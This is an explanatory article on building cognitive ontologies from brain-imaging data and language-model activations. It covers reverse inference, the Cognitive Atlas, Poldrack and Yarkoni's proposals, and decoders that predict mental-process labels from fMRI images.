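# Data-driven cognitive ontologies from brain activity and language model activations

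## What is a cognitive ontology, and how can activity data bear on it?

A cognitive ontology is an explicit statement of which mental processes exist and how they relate to one another and to the tasks psychologists use to study them. For example, it might list working memory, the ability to hold a little information in mind for a few seconds, as a kind of memory and name a laboratory task that measures it. Psychologists have long relied on a similar, mostly unwritten list, and took many of its categories (memory, attention, reasoning, emotion) from philosophy and everyday speech. Since about 2005, some neuroscientists have tried to test and revise the list using recordings of brain activity. Since 2023, researchers have applied similar methods to language models, the neural networks that produce the text in chatbots, where every internal value can be measured.

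A scanner records only activity at places in the brain, so someone has to decide which mental terms describe what the person was doing at the time. Much of the field's difficulty lies in this step.

### Two senses of "ontology"

In philosophy, ontology is the study of what exists, and the ontology of a theory is the set of things that must exist if the theory is true. Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016), in *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies*, a review that urges psychologists to write their concepts down formally, connect this usage with W. V. Quine. In computer science, the word has a more practical meaning. Gruber (1993), in *A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications*, wanted AI programs to share and reuse each other's knowledge, which requires a common vocabulary. His often-quoted definition of an ontology is an "explicit specification of a conceptualization". In practice,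 this is a file that lists concepts, gives each an identifier and states the relations between them in a form that a program can process. If the file contains "recognition memory is a kind of memory" and "memory is a kind of mental process", a program can infer that recognition memory is a kind of mental process.

The program will draw that inference whether or not recognition memory exists, so a file can be formally correct without describing anything real. People who build cognitive ontologies usually also want an ontology in the philosopher's sense, a list of processes that actually exist. Philosophers disagree about whether brain data could ever provide one.

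### Constructs, tasks and contrasts

Working memory is a construct, an unobserved mental process or ability that psychologists postulate to explain performance. A task, by contrast, is the observable procedure they give to a participant. In a standard task that Saul Sternberg introduced in the 1960s, the participant memorises a short list of digits, waits a few seconds with the list out of sight, then sees a single test digit and reports whether it was on the list. In *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (1966), Sternberg found that the average response time rose linearly with the length of the list. He concluded that people compare the test digit with each remembered digit in turn, at 25 to 30 digits a second, or roughly 33 to 40 milliseconds each.

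Sternberg asked how people retrieve a symbol from recent memory. *The Sternberg Paradigm* (2021) describes his procedure as a classic measure of working memory, in which the length of the list controls how full the store is. So one literature uses the task to measure a scanning process and another uses it to measure storage capacity, and the choice between them depends on a theory of how people do the task.

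A contrast is the difference between two conditions of a task, meant to isolate one construct. In the Sternberg task, subtracting two-digit trials from six-digit trials gives a contrast for memory load. Subtracting trials where the test digit was not on the list from trials where it was gives another contrast, but load is the same in both conditions and the difference has more to do with recognising a match. So "the Sternberg task measures working memory" is at best shorthand for a claim about one of its contrasts.

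Researchers often use the shorthand. Poldrack and Yarkoni counted more than 1,800 papers in PubMed, the index of biomedical literature, with the phrase "working memory task" in the title or abstract. They found "N-back working memory task" in 99 abstracts. In the N-back task, participants watch a stream of items and respond when the current one matches the one *n* steps earlier, and other researchers seriously doubt that this is a valid measure of working memory. Psychologists also use the same task to measure different abilities. *How to build a cognitive ontology*, a philosophical paper, gives the example of the Wisconsin card-sorting task, which is used to measure both working memory and switching between tasks.

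Even studies that use the same task name can use different procedures, so pooling studies by task name also pools these differences. *The Sternberg Paradigm* describes digits that appear one after another, while *Exploring the n-back task* (2025) describes a Sternberg task in which the items appear all at once. *The cognitive paradigm ontology* (2012), which offers a vocabulary for describing experiments, warns that procedures with the same name vary tremendously in their stimuli, responses and instructions.

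### From brain activity to mental process

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, not the firing of nerve cells. Active tissue receives more oxygenated blood over the following seconds, and the scanner measures this change in voxels, small cubes of brain typically a few millimetres across. Because the whole brain is always active, the raw signal during a task means little, so researchers subtract the signal in one condition from the signal in another. *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images* (2022) describes the standard analysis as measuring local differences in oxygen supply between a target condition, which includes the process of interest, and a control condition.

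Subtraction isolates a process only if the two conditions differ in that process alone. Psychologists call this assumption pure insertion and trace it to the nineteenth-century physiologist Donders. Poldrack and Yarkoni think it is false in many cases, perhaps most. For example, people who press a button at each new picture also watch more alertly for changes than people who view the same pictures passively, so subtracting the passive condition leaves activity related to visual attention as well as movement. Memory load contrasts have the same problem, since participants who can no longer keep up with a long list may become frustrated, and the contrast then includes activity related to frustration.

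Another problem is that the fMRI signal adds up over the duration of the activity, so a process that lasts longer looks stronger. At Sternberg's rate, four extra digits add 130 to 160 milliseconds of comparison to each trial. A region that is simply active until the response could therefore show an effect of load only because it is active for longer.

Even if a task isolated working memory perfectly and always activated the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the side of the frontal lobe, this would show only that working memory is sufficient to activate the region. Other processes may activate it too, so activity there doesn't prove that a person is using working memory. Inferring a mental process from observed activity is called reverse inference, and it is easy to get wrong. *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*, a set of lecture slides by Poldrack, collects examples from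 newspapers. A 2007 opinion article interpreted activity in the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, as voters' disgust at a politician. In 2011 another writer interpreted activity in the same structure as people's love for their iPhones. Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists replied that the insula is active in as many as a third of all brain imaging studies.

Bayes' rule shows how much such a region can tell. Write M for "the mental process is engaged" and A for "the region is active". Then

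P(M | A) = P(A | M) × P(M) / [P(A | M) × P(M) + P(A | not M) × P(not M)]

Suppose the process has a prior probability of 0.2, and the region is active 80% of the time when the process is engaged. If the region is also active in 60% of other cases, seeing it active raises the probability only slightly, to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.48) = 0.25. If it is active in only 10% of other cases, the probability rises to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08) = 0.67. The results differ only because of how often the region is active when the process is not engaged, which a single experiment with one target and one control condition cannot establish.

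Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, applied the formula to 3,222 experimental comparisons from BrainMap, a database of published imaging results. He asked whether activity in Broca's area, a left frontal region traditionally linked to speech, indicates language. The region was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19%) and in 199 of 2,353 others (8%). If the odds of language were even beforehand, activity there raises its probability to 0.69. The odds rise by a factor of 2.3, which is weak evidence by the usual convention. The factor was 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide around the same point and 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide, so the evidence is weak partly because a large area of the brain is treated as a single unit.

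Poldrack's calculation relies on an existing list of categories, and this limit matters more here than the modest result. To count "language comparisons", he had to accept BrainMap's coding of which experiments involved language, though he complains that its categories are coarse. Reverse inference of this kind can show that activity in a region is poor evidence for a category on the list, but it cannot propose a new one.

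### Activity inside a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Unlike with a brain scanner, a researcher can read every activation exactly and get essentially the same values by running the same text through the same model again.

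Individual units are nonetheless hard to interpret, because many respond to several unrelated things. The likely reason, according to Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, is that a model represents more features than it has dimensions to put them in and so has to overlay them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train to undo the overlay. It takes an activation x and computes

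z = σ(x W_enc + b_enc), then x̂ = z W_dec + b_dec

The vector z is much longer than x, and the function σ helps keep most entries of z at zero on any given input. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b until x̂ is close to x. The SAE approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is a feature that is active on a minority of inputs.

Features don't come with names, so researchers usually collect the passages on which a feature is most active and ask another language model what they have in common. Liu and Deng object that this yields only a correlation. It identifies the contexts in which a feature appears but not what would change if the feature were absent, a problem similar to the one with the insula. In a model, an experimenter can test this directly by setting one entry of z to zero, subtracting that feature's contribution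 from the activation, and running the rest of the model. Liu and Deng did this with features whose weights tied them to a coherent cluster of words, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". In 88 to 100% of comparisons, removing such a feature changed the model's score for the associated word more than removing a matched feature with no such cluster. By their criterion, about a quarter of the features in two of Google's Gemma models had such a clear link to output words. That fraction depends on thresholds they chose, but they also describe features that could shift the model's attention from one word to another without representing any word, and these are hard to name in everyday vocabulary.

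A circuit is a set of connected model components that together carry out a particular computation. For example, one component tags each word with the word before it, and a component in a later layer uses those tags to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it. Together they continue a repeated phrase, which neither can do alone. Features and circuits are different candidates for the entries of an ontology, because a feature resembles content that the model registers and a circuit resembles an operation that it performs.

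### One table, four methods

Activity data from brains and models can both be arranged in a table. Each row is a condition, such as a task, a contrast or a set of prompts, and each column is a unit, such as a voxel, a brain region, a model neuron or an SAE feature. Each cell holds the activity of that unit in that condition. With enough varied rows, the table shows how each unit behaves across many tasks, which is the information reverse inference needs. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* (2018) argues for covering many tasks because activity in a single study results from that study's task, so a conclusion about mental processes may merely capture the task. Researchers can also use the table to go beyond reverse inference, by hiding the row names, grouping rows or columns that behave alike, and only then comparing the groups with the psychologist's list.

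An invented example, small enough to check by hand, has four tasks and four units.

| Condition | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Recalling digits | 8 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Recalling a story | 1 | 0 | 9 | 8 |
| Judging a character's motives | 0 | 1 | 8 | 9 |

*Clustering* groups the rows, or the columns, that are most alike. A common measure of likeness is cosine similarity, which multiplies two rows entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the rows' lengths. Identical rows score 1 and rows with no overlap score 0. Adding numbers and recalling digits score 144/146, or 0.99, as do recalling a story and judging motives. Recalling digits and recalling a story, which a psychologist would class together as memory tasks, score only 16/146, or 0.11. Clustering the columns instead gives parcels, which are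 groups of units that respond alike. Here, Units 1 and 2 form one parcel and Units 3 and 4 form another. Ordinary clustering allows no partial membership, which is awkward for a region like the insula that is active in many different tasks.

*Factor analysis* looks for a small number of hidden variables that would produce the correlations among measured variables, while allowing each measured variable some variation of its own. Psychologists developed it for test scores, with people as the rows and tasks as the columns. *A task is a task is a task* (2014) recommends checking whether tasks that supposedly measure the same construct correlate. If people who do well on one working memory task do no better on another, the tasks may measure different constructs, or variation specific to each task may be hiding what they share. Factor analysis can also compare ontologies. For example, Poldrack's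 slides show how the same correlations among four tasks might be explained by two factors, inhibition and updating, or by a single factor, executive function. In the invented table, a single dimension contrasting numbers with stories carries 98% of the variation around the units' averages. Real data are rarely that simple, and many differently rotated sets of factors fit the same correlations equally well, so the analyst has to add a rule for choosing among them.

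*Independent component analysis* treats each row as a blend of several source patterns and searches for patterns that are statistically independent, meaning that a unit's weight in one doesn't help predict its weight in another. Given recordings from several microphones in a room, it can separate the individual voices. A unit may belong to several components. The method needs many units to estimate independence, and four are far too few.

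*Topic models*, which come from text analysis, describe each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of probabilities over words, and they infer both from word counts. Neuroscientists can run them on articles that report brain scans to find which psychological terms occur together. They can also treat conditions as documents and activity as word counts. With the second approach, the invented table needs roughly two topics, one for Units 1 and 2 and one for Units 3 and 4. For adding numbers, 17 of the 18 counts come from Units 1 and 2.

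None of these methods labels the groups it finds, and in all of them the analyst chooses the number of groups, either directly or by choosing a rule that sets it.

The split in the invented table is clean, and it cuts across the human label "memory". The two recall tasks average 4.5 in every unit, and so do the other two tasks, so a contrast of "memory" minus "not memory" would be zero in every unit. This could be read as a reason to revise the ontology by replacing memory with two new entries, numerical thinking and the understanding of people.

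But the two groups of tasks also differ in what they present, since both tasks in one group use digits and both in the other use prose. Units 1 and 2 may respond to the look of numerals, or in a language model to the tokens that stand for them, rather than to thinking about quantity. The table would be the same in either case. The memory contrast was also unfair, because people must hold numbers in mind to add them and must remember what a character did to judge that character. Memory might also depend on units that nobody recorded.

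A new row could separate these readings by presenting the addition as a story, in which Anna has nine apples and her brother brings her eight more. Activity near (9, 8, 1, 0) would mean that Units 1 and 2 go with calculation, while activity near (1, 0, 9, 8) would mean that they go with numerals. Adding more sums in digits and more stories in prose would not help, because it would only make the same two groups clearer.

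## What did Poldrack and Yarkoni propose, and what is the Cognitive Atlas?

Brain data can count for or against an entry on the psychologist's list only if someone has written down the list and defined its entries. Poldrack and Yarkoni argue that psychologists have not done this. A molecular biologist who writes about the protein DARPP-32 can give its entry number in a public database, and a reader can then check that another paper's "protein phosphatase 1 regulatory subunit 1B" is the same protein. Psychologists had nothing comparable for working memory. The review proposes that they build such a resource and use very large collections of brain data to help revise it. The Cognitive Atlas, a public website that Poldrack and others began developing in 2008, is an attempt to provide that resource.

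### Disagreement about what the terms mean

Poldrack and Yarkoni collected four definitions of working memory from papers published between 2012 and 2014. Jeneson and Squire define it as the active maintenance of a limited amount of information. Larocque and colleagues define it as manipulating and using information in short-term memory to guide behaviour. Rottschy and colleagues define it as the capability to memorise, retrieve and use information for a limited time. Wilhelm and colleagues define it as a hypothetical system that gives other processes access to the information they need.

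These definitions can classify the same task differently. Someone who holds six digits in mind for Sternberg's test is maintaining information but not manipulating it. In letter-number sequencing, another common test, participants hear a mix of letters and numbers and have to sort them before repeating them, which is manipulation. A brain-scanning study of either task could be titled "the neural basis of working memory", though the two studies would address different questions. The definitions also differ on whether working memory is a process, a system or a capability. A process starts and stops, so researchers can ask whether it was happening during a scan, whereas a person has a system or a capability even when not using it.

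*The Cognitive Atlas* (Poldrack, Kittur and colleagues, 2011) had already described a further sense of "working memory" from research on rats, where it means remembering which arms of a maze hold food this time. That is closer to what researchers on human memory call episodic memory, the memory of particular events. The paper also describes the reverse problem, that researchers use several terms for one process. They may call holding information in mind "short-term memory" or "active maintenance", and a search for "working memory" will miss those papers. In February 2011, a search combining "working memory" with terms for brain recording and brain damage found 2,613 papers. Because of these two problems, the results included some papers on other processes and left out some on holding information in mind.

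Poldrack and Yarkoni worry that psychologists have no good way to settle the disagreements that are normal in any science. They quote the psychologist Walter Mischel, who joked that psychological theories are like toothbrushes because "no self-respecting person wants to use anyone else's". The textbook remedy is a critical experiment whose outcome only one theory can explain, but they think it is very hard to find cases in which such an experiment made psychologists give up a theory. They blame much of the difficulty on how loosely psychologists state their theories. For example, personality researchers have long argued over whether the core of extraversion is sensitivity to reward, positive mood or sociability. Poldrack and Yarkoni suspect that the camps may just be using the word for different, overlapping sets of behaviour. If so, arguing about which is the true extraversion would be as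 pointless as arguing about whether aquamarine is really blue or green.

### Why a single study cannot show selectivity

Agreed definitions would not solve the problem of reverse inference, because a single experiment cannot show that a region is selective for a process, meaning that it is active mainly when people use that process. Poldrack and Yarkoni draw a parallel with response times. People respond more slowly when they have more to remember, and also when the pictures on the screen are smaller. It seems natural to attribute the first delay to the load on working memory, but few psychologists would explain the second that way. The memory explanation sounds reasonable only because everyone knows which task the participants were doing.

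Poldrack and Yarkoni think reverse inference is possible in principle but difficult in practice, because no single study can include enough different tasks. The obvious solution is to pool published studies. By the time of their review, BrainMap held more than 100,000 locations of activity from over 2,600 fMRI studies, but people had to code each study by hand and could not keep up with the literature. Neurosynth, a database that Yarkoni and colleagues introduced in 2011, instead uses a program to extract the reported locations and the terms used in each article, and it already covered more than 10,000 studies by then. However, the program has a high error rate for any one study, and it cannot reliably distinguish increases in activity from decreases.

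Chang and colleagues (2013) used Neurosynth to study the insula, which newspaper writers had linked to both disgust and love. They separated two questions that are easily confused in a single study: which tasks activate a region, and which processes are most likely when it is active. Nearly all tasks activated the front part of the insula, but the most likely processes given activity there were switching between tasks and holding back a response. Poldrack and Yarkoni take this as a sign that the region does something basic to all goal-directed behaviour, which would explain why so many tasks activate it. The result still depends on the words researchers chose for their articles, so it is affected by the same confusion over terms.

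They describe two other uses of large datasets. One is to look for hidden structure, such as components in brain activity or topics in the text of articles. The other is decoding, which means training a program to predict from a brain image what the person was doing. In 2009 Poldrack and colleagues trained a classifier on some people's scans and used it to identify, with more than 80% accuracy, which of eight tasks other people were performing. In 2013 they distinguished 26 contrasts with over 50% accuracy, where guessing at random would give about 4%. The classifier often confused similar tasks from different studies, which suggests that it had learned something general about the tasks and not just quirks of each experiment. But predicting that someone was doing the "Sternberg task" doesn't show which processes the task involves.

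### Neither bottom-up nor top-down

The 2016 review explicitly rejects a purely bottom-up approach, which would derive the categories of the mind from brain data alone. The entry on cognitive ontology in OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, attributes a different view to Poldrack and his collaborators, that researchers should rebuild their ontologies "in a bottom-up, data-driven way". It likens this view to the philosopher Paul Churchland's thesis that common-sense psychology is a false theory that cognitive science will completely replace. The entry supports its reading with an earlier paper, *Cognitive neuroscience 2.0* by Yarkoni, Poldrack and colleagues (2010), which reviews efforts to combine data across studies and laboratories.

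The description fits Cathy Price and Karl Friston better, whose 2005 paper started much of the current debate. Klein (2012) summarises their argument in *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses*. A patch on the underside of the left hemisphere responds more to written words than to checkerboards, so other researchers had called it the visual word form area. Price and Friston pointed out that it is also active when people name pictures, name patches of colour or tell braille words from nonwords. They concluded that the label was too specific and that the region must do something more abstract that all these tasks need, which they proposed to call "sensorimotor integration". They wanted a label of this kind for every region, so that activity would predict function and function would predict activity. Klein objects that nearly all of the cortex integrates sensation with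 movement at some level of description, so the label is compatible with almost any theory of reading.

Poldrack and Yarkoni have a different reason for not starting from the brain. The parcels that best summarise brain activity need not match a division into mental processes, and they think the two almost certainly won't match. They expect no single region or network to correspond to working memory or episodic recall, just as nobody expects a single gene to. fMRI adds a further difficulty, because most psychological processes take place over milliseconds, while an fMRI image blends everything that happened during a stretch of mental activity. It may therefore be unable to distinguish two mental functions that use the same basic operations in a different order.

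They also reject the opposite approach, which takes working memory as given and looks for its place in the brain. That approach faces the problem of reverse inference, and different laboratories would be looking for different things. So they want to use brain data to revise psychological categories without letting the data alone determine them. The hard cases are those where the categories and the data don't match.

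Poldrack and Yarkoni's main example compares two models of some behaviour. One has a single free parameter and explains 92% of the variance, and the other has eight and explains 93%. A statistician would normally choose the simple model, since the seven extra parameters explain only one more percentage point of the variance. But Poldrack and Yarkoni argue that the eight-parameter model is probably more useful to science if each of its parameters corresponds closely to a well-defined biological variable, while the single parameter correlates weakly with activity all over the brain. If the single parameter were called "working memory capacity", their argument would be a reason to replace that one entry in the ontology with eight.

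The statistical half of the example depends on the amount of data. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard score that penalises each added parameter, is *n* ln(0.08) + ln *n* for the simple model and *n* ln(0.07) + 8 ln *n* for the complex one, where *n* is the number of observations and a lower score is better. The simple model scores better only below about 300 observations. The example is therefore strongest for small samples, where behaviour alone favours the simple model and biological evidence has to outweigh that result. It also assumes that someone has already identified the eight biological variables, which is a large part of what cognitive neuroscientists are trying to do.

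Poldrack and Yarkoni also give reasons to keep the term "working memory". There may be no replacement that both matches the biology and is simple enough for psychologists to use. If the only accurate substitute were a long list of separate mechanisms, dropping the term might leave the science worse off, a point they trace to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's criticism of reductionism. Nobody can say whether a new framework is more productive than the old one until somebody has proposed and tested it. Poldrack and Yarkoni know of no algorithm for telling a concept that is no longer useful from one that is still useful despite lacking a biological counterpart. They expect researchers to decide case by case and to disagree. Poldrack discussed the same issues in an interview on the podcast Brain Inspired, and the host's summary was that people must still make important decisions about how to divide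 up the mind.

They also doubt that there is a single correct ontology. They argue that human cognition is so complicated that any description short enough for people to read will probably lose a lot of information, and different descriptions can lose different information. One researcher may prefer the entries that best match brain structures, and another the shortest list that predicts behaviour. Which is better depends on what the ontology is for. This makes their proposal easier to defend, but it also limits how well brain data can test an ontology, because a mismatch with the brain counts against an ontology only if it was meant to match the brain.

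If no list is uniquely correct, the reason to write one down has to be practical. Poldrack and Yarkoni hope that it would let a computer show where researchers really disagree. Suppose two researchers argue about whether the episodic buffer, a store that combines information from different sources, is a central part of working memory. Each would enter the tasks they consider essential to working memory, and the program would compare the lists and the other constructs linked to each. The researchers might agree on how working memory relates to everything else and only apply the term to different tasks. In other cases they would still disagree after the comparison. For example, some psychologists think people suppress a habitual response with an active process of inhibition, while others think competition between possible responses is enough. The two theories predict different patterns of similarity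 in behaviour and brain activity across many tasks, and with enough well-labelled data a researcher could check which pattern fits better.

### What an entry in the Cognitive Atlas contains

The Atlas separates "concepts" from "tasks". Concepts are what researchers postulate, or constructs in the sense used here. They can be mental processes or mental representations, but contributors need not specify which, because some theories of the mind do without representations. Tasks are the procedures researchers use in the laboratory. Poldrack and colleagues made this distinction because nearly everyone agrees on what a given task is, but many debates in cognitive science are about what it measures.

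Each task has conditions, contrasts and indicators. Poldrack and Yarkoni illustrate the scheme with Alan Baddeley's theory, which divides working memory into a central executive and subordinate stores. One of these, the phonological loop, deals with words and includes an acoustic store that holds them by their sound. If people remember words this way, they should find a list of similar-sounding words, such as "cat, cap, can", harder to remember than a list of words that sound different. An entry for this part of the theory looks roughly like this:

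| Element | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | the construct | acoustic store |
| Task | the procedure | short-term memory for a list of words |
| Conditions | the versions of the task that researchers compare | words that sound alike; words that sound different |
| Contrast | the comparison between conditions | alike minus different |
| Indicator | what researchers record | response time or accuracy |

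Three relations connect the entries. *Is-a* marks one thing as a kind of another, as in "phonological working memory is a kind of working memory". *Part-of* marks one thing as part of a larger whole, as in "the acoustic store is part of the phonological loop". *Measured-by* links a concept to a contrast, as in "the acoustic store is measured by the alike-minus-different contrast". The first two come from an existing standard for biomedical ontologies, and the Atlas team added the third for psychology. The team also planned relations for the order of processes and for tasks that descend from other tasks, but had not built all of them by 2011.

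The software in *Automated, Efficient, and Accelerated Knowledge Modeling of the Cognitive Neuroimaging Literature* uses the *is-a* relations to label articles. Declarative memory, which holds facts and events, is a kind of memory, so if an article mentions memory four times and declarative memory six times, the software counts ten mentions of memory. The *part-of* relations don't work this way, because the acoustic store is part of the phonological loop but isn't a kind of loop.

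The Atlas team linked concepts to contrasts rather than whole tasks because different contrasts within one task can reflect different constructs, as in the Sternberg task. In the Stroop task, participants name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour (incongruent), the same colour (congruent) or something unrelated (neutral). Poldrack and colleagues give "conflict processing is measured by incongruent minus congruent" as a typical entry. Comparing the neutral condition with rest would instead reflect seeing, reading and speaking, so saying that "the Stroop task" measures conflict would hide the difference between the two contrasts. Some researchers call the Stroop task an inhibition task, although others have disputed for decades whether an active process of inhibition causes the Stroop effect.

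Contributors have not always followed this design. *Interdisciplinary perspectives on the development, integration, and application of cognitive ontologies* gives, as an example of a statement in the Atlas, "pattern comparison task measures processing capacity", which links a construct to an entire task. *The Experiment Factory* describes a library of reusable behavioural experiments in which users can look up those that people have asserted to measure a construct such as "risk seeking". Linking constructs to whole tasks makes it easier to find a task, but it brings back the shorthand that the contrasts were meant to eliminate.

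Even a properly written *measured-by* entry is only a theoretical claim. It has the same form whether the evidence for it is strong or weak, and it does not establish that the two conditions differ in only one process. The Atlas records what researchers believe about the mind, and nobody derived its concepts or relations from brain data. The first vocabulary, of more than 800 terms, came from publications in psychology and neuroscience, and three of the project's founders selected and edited it by hand. The Cognitive Atlas website describes its subject as "the state of current thought in cognitive science". *Revealing Relationships Among Cognitive Functions Using Functional Connectivity* says that most of the relations in existing atlases and ontologies of psychology come from psychologists' common sense, and that these resources may miss relations present in experimental data. This criticism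 is fair if someone uses the Atlas as evidence about how the mind is organised, but it has less force if they use it as a list of what there is to test.

The founders chose something closer to Wikipedia, with a discussion attached to each concept and relation, because they thought a consistent ontology written among themselves would be useless to anyone who did not share their assumptions. If people in a discussion turn out to mean different things by a term, editors can split it, so that "working memory" becomes separate entries for maintenance, manipulation and memory for changing events. They can also mark two terms, such as "declarative memory" and "explicit memory", as synonyms. The Atlas can therefore hold several incompatible ontologies at once. This makes it a better record of the field, but it is not itself a theory that brain data could confirm or refute, so a researcher has to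 pick out one set of claims to test.

### The Gene Ontology as a model

The Atlas team took inspiration from the Gene Ontology, which biologists and computer scientists started in the late 1990s. By the 2016 review, it had more than 26,000 entries for biological processes, nearly 10,000 for molecular functions and over 3,600 for parts of cells. Every entry keeps the same identifier even if biologists rename what it describes. *Is-a* and *part-of* relations connect the entries, as they do in the Atlas.

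Much of its value comes from more than two million annotations, which link entries to particular proteins and RNA molecules and record the kind of evidence for each link. A biologist who finds that a treatment switches on 200 genes can use the annotations to check which biological processes appear among those genes more often than expected by chance. Poldrack and Yarkoni want a similar resource for the mind, so that a researcher could submit a pattern of brain activity and learn which constructs it supports.

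MeSH, the vocabulary that PubMed uses to index medical articles, covered psychology poorly. Poldrack and colleagues found six headings under "Cognition", among them intuition, cognitive dissonance and imagination. When they searched PubMed for "sublexical route", a term for reading a word by sounding it out, the search also covered articles on routes of drug administration. A better vocabulary would fix such errors whether or not its entries describe real processes.

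The comparison with genes is limited because psychological concepts are less well established than biological entities. Poldrack and Yarkoni acknowledge that geneticists are very unlikely to decide they were wrong about the four bases of DNA, while major psychological concepts go in and out of fashion without being refuted. A biologist can also isolate a protein and show that it is the one in the database, but the evidence that the entry for working memory refers to anything comes from the same tasks and contrasts whose meaning is in dispute. The Atlas also links to data in other databases rather than storing its own. In 2011, users could attach a publication to an entry but could not yet mark whether it supported or contradicted the claim.

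### Size and upkeep

In 2011 the Atlas had 708 concepts and 196 tasks. Of these 904 terms, 795 had definitions, though Poldrack and colleagues admitted that an expert would find most of the definitions inadequate. The Atlas had fewer than 900 relations, or about one per term, even though Poldrack and colleagues considered the relations the most interesting part. By 2022, according to *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images*, the Atlas described more than 800 concepts and 700 tasks. Most of the growth was therefore in tasks, on which researchers agree, while the number of concepts grew by perhaps a sixth. *Automated, Efficient, and Accelerated Knowledge Modeling* counts 1,744 terms in all, including disorders, which the Atlas imports from a separate medical ontology.

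It is less clear how actively anyone maintains the Cognitive Atlas, because its website's description of the project gives neither a current size nor a date of last revision. The website lists Poldrack as leader and a US National Science Foundation grant as its support, and invites experts to request an editing account. Other software can read the contents through the Cognitive Atlas's programming interface but cannot change them, so contributors have to use the website.

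Researchers use the Atlas mostly as a source of terms. *Mapping cerebral blood perfusion and its links to multi-scale brain organization*, a study of blood flow in the brain, used 124 of Neurosynth's 1,334 terms. The researchers chose terms that were also in the Atlas to avoid picking ones that suited them. That protects against one kind of bias, but the list includes both "attention" and "visual attention", as well as "eating" and "sleep". An analysis that treats the 124 terms as separate mental functions ignores the relations between them that make the Atlas an ontology.

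### Predicting the terms from brain images

A harder test is to predict from a brain image which constructs the experimenters had assigned to the task. Koyejo and Poldrack (2013), in *Decoding Cognitive Processes from Functional MRI*, tried this with 479 images from 26 contrasts in OpenfMRI, a public database. They started from concepts in the Atlas and had experts refine the list to 22 labels, such as vision, working memory, response inhibition and reward. Most contrasts involve several processes despite the experimenters' efforts to isolate one, so each image had between one and nine labels, 3.5 on average. They trained a separate classifier for each label to predict whether it applied.

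They scored each prediction by comparing the predicted labels with those the experts had assigned. Suppose an image has the labels vision, working memory and decision making, and the classifier predicts vision, working memory, conflict and action execution. Two labels appear in both sets. Precision is the share of predicted labels that are right, 2/4 or 0.50. Recall is the share of true labels that the classifier found, 2/3 or 0.67. They define accuracy as the number of shared labels divided by the number of distinct labels across both sets, 2/5 or 0.40. Their logistic regression classifier averaged 0.53 for precision, 0.68 for recall and 0.44 for accuracy. A baseline that guessed labels according to their frequency scored 0.21, 0.18 and 0.12.

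The classifiers predicted the labels better than chance. Koyejo and Poldrack shuffled the labels 1,000 times, and the real scores were better than the shuffled ones at the 0.001 significance level. But about half of the predicted labels were wrong. Wrong predictions tended to be common labels, and vision was more than 20 times as common as spatial attention, the rarest. The classifiers may also have learned to identify contrasts rather than mental processes. Every image of a contrast carries the same labels, and there were about 18 images per contrast. Koyejo and Poldrack divided the data into five parts for training and testing, but do not report keeping all images of a contrast in the same part. If they did not, a classifier could have recognised the contrast from other people's scans and returned its labels without detecting working memory as such.

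In *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping*, Varoquaux, Poldrack and five colleagues dealt with this by testing their decoder on studies it had never seen. They combined 30 studies, with 837 participants, 196 conditions and almost 7,000 images, and repeatedly trained the decoder on 27 studies and tested it on the other three. The decoder first uses small classifiers to distinguish between related terms supplied by the ontology, such as faces and places or the left hand and the right. Another set of classifiers then combines these answers to decide whether each term applies. The first step is needed because a simple detector for right-hand movement would learn mainly from comparisons with tasks that involve no hands, and would then label most left-hand movements as right-hand ones.

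This decoder predicted the terms for unseen studies better than the standard methods the researchers tried. It failed on some terms, including viewing digits, and was more accurate for new participants from a familiar study than for participants from a new study. That gap shows that part of what looks like a mental process in the data is specific to the experiment.

Varoquaux and colleagues got this result with terms that few people would dispute. Only one of their 19 terms, "language", came from the Cognitive Atlas. The others, which included "faces", "auditory", "left foot" and "calculation", came mainly from the Cognitive Paradigm Ontology, which describes what participants see, hear and do. A term had to appear in several studies to be tested, and their 30 studies overlapped too little on higher mental processes. They also call the annotation of processes such as working memory "challenging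 and often contentious", and *Learning Neural Representations* identifies consistent labelling across studies as a major obstacle to decoding on a larger scale. Varoquaux and colleagues therefore mostly predicted features of tasks, while Koyejo and Poldrack predicted constructs but used a weaker test.

The decoder was limited to the terms on its list, as was Poldrack's estimate for Broca's area. Varoquaux and colleagues found that "calculation" was linked to a part of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, that earlier studies had associated with working memory. They point out that mental arithmetic relies heavily on working memory, but their ontology had no entry for working memory, so the decoder labelled the region "calculation". They suggest that researchers could run the same analysis with rival ontologies and keep the one that fits the data best, once someone has worked out a measure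 for comparing them.

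## How are mental domains extracted from brain images and published studies?

To find groupings that are not already in an ontology, researchers can group brain activity from many tasks and then name the groups. Most of this work uses published results.

Ordinary meta-analysis also pools published results, but it starts from a label, such as "working memory". A researcher gathers studies intended to measure it and looks for the brain regions their results share. *Towards an ontology of cognitive processes and their neural substrates* (2020) calls this approach top-down because it assumes that the tasks engage the process they are supposed to measure. The methods below relax that assumption to different degrees, and each uses human labels at a different point.

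### Independent components from reported locations

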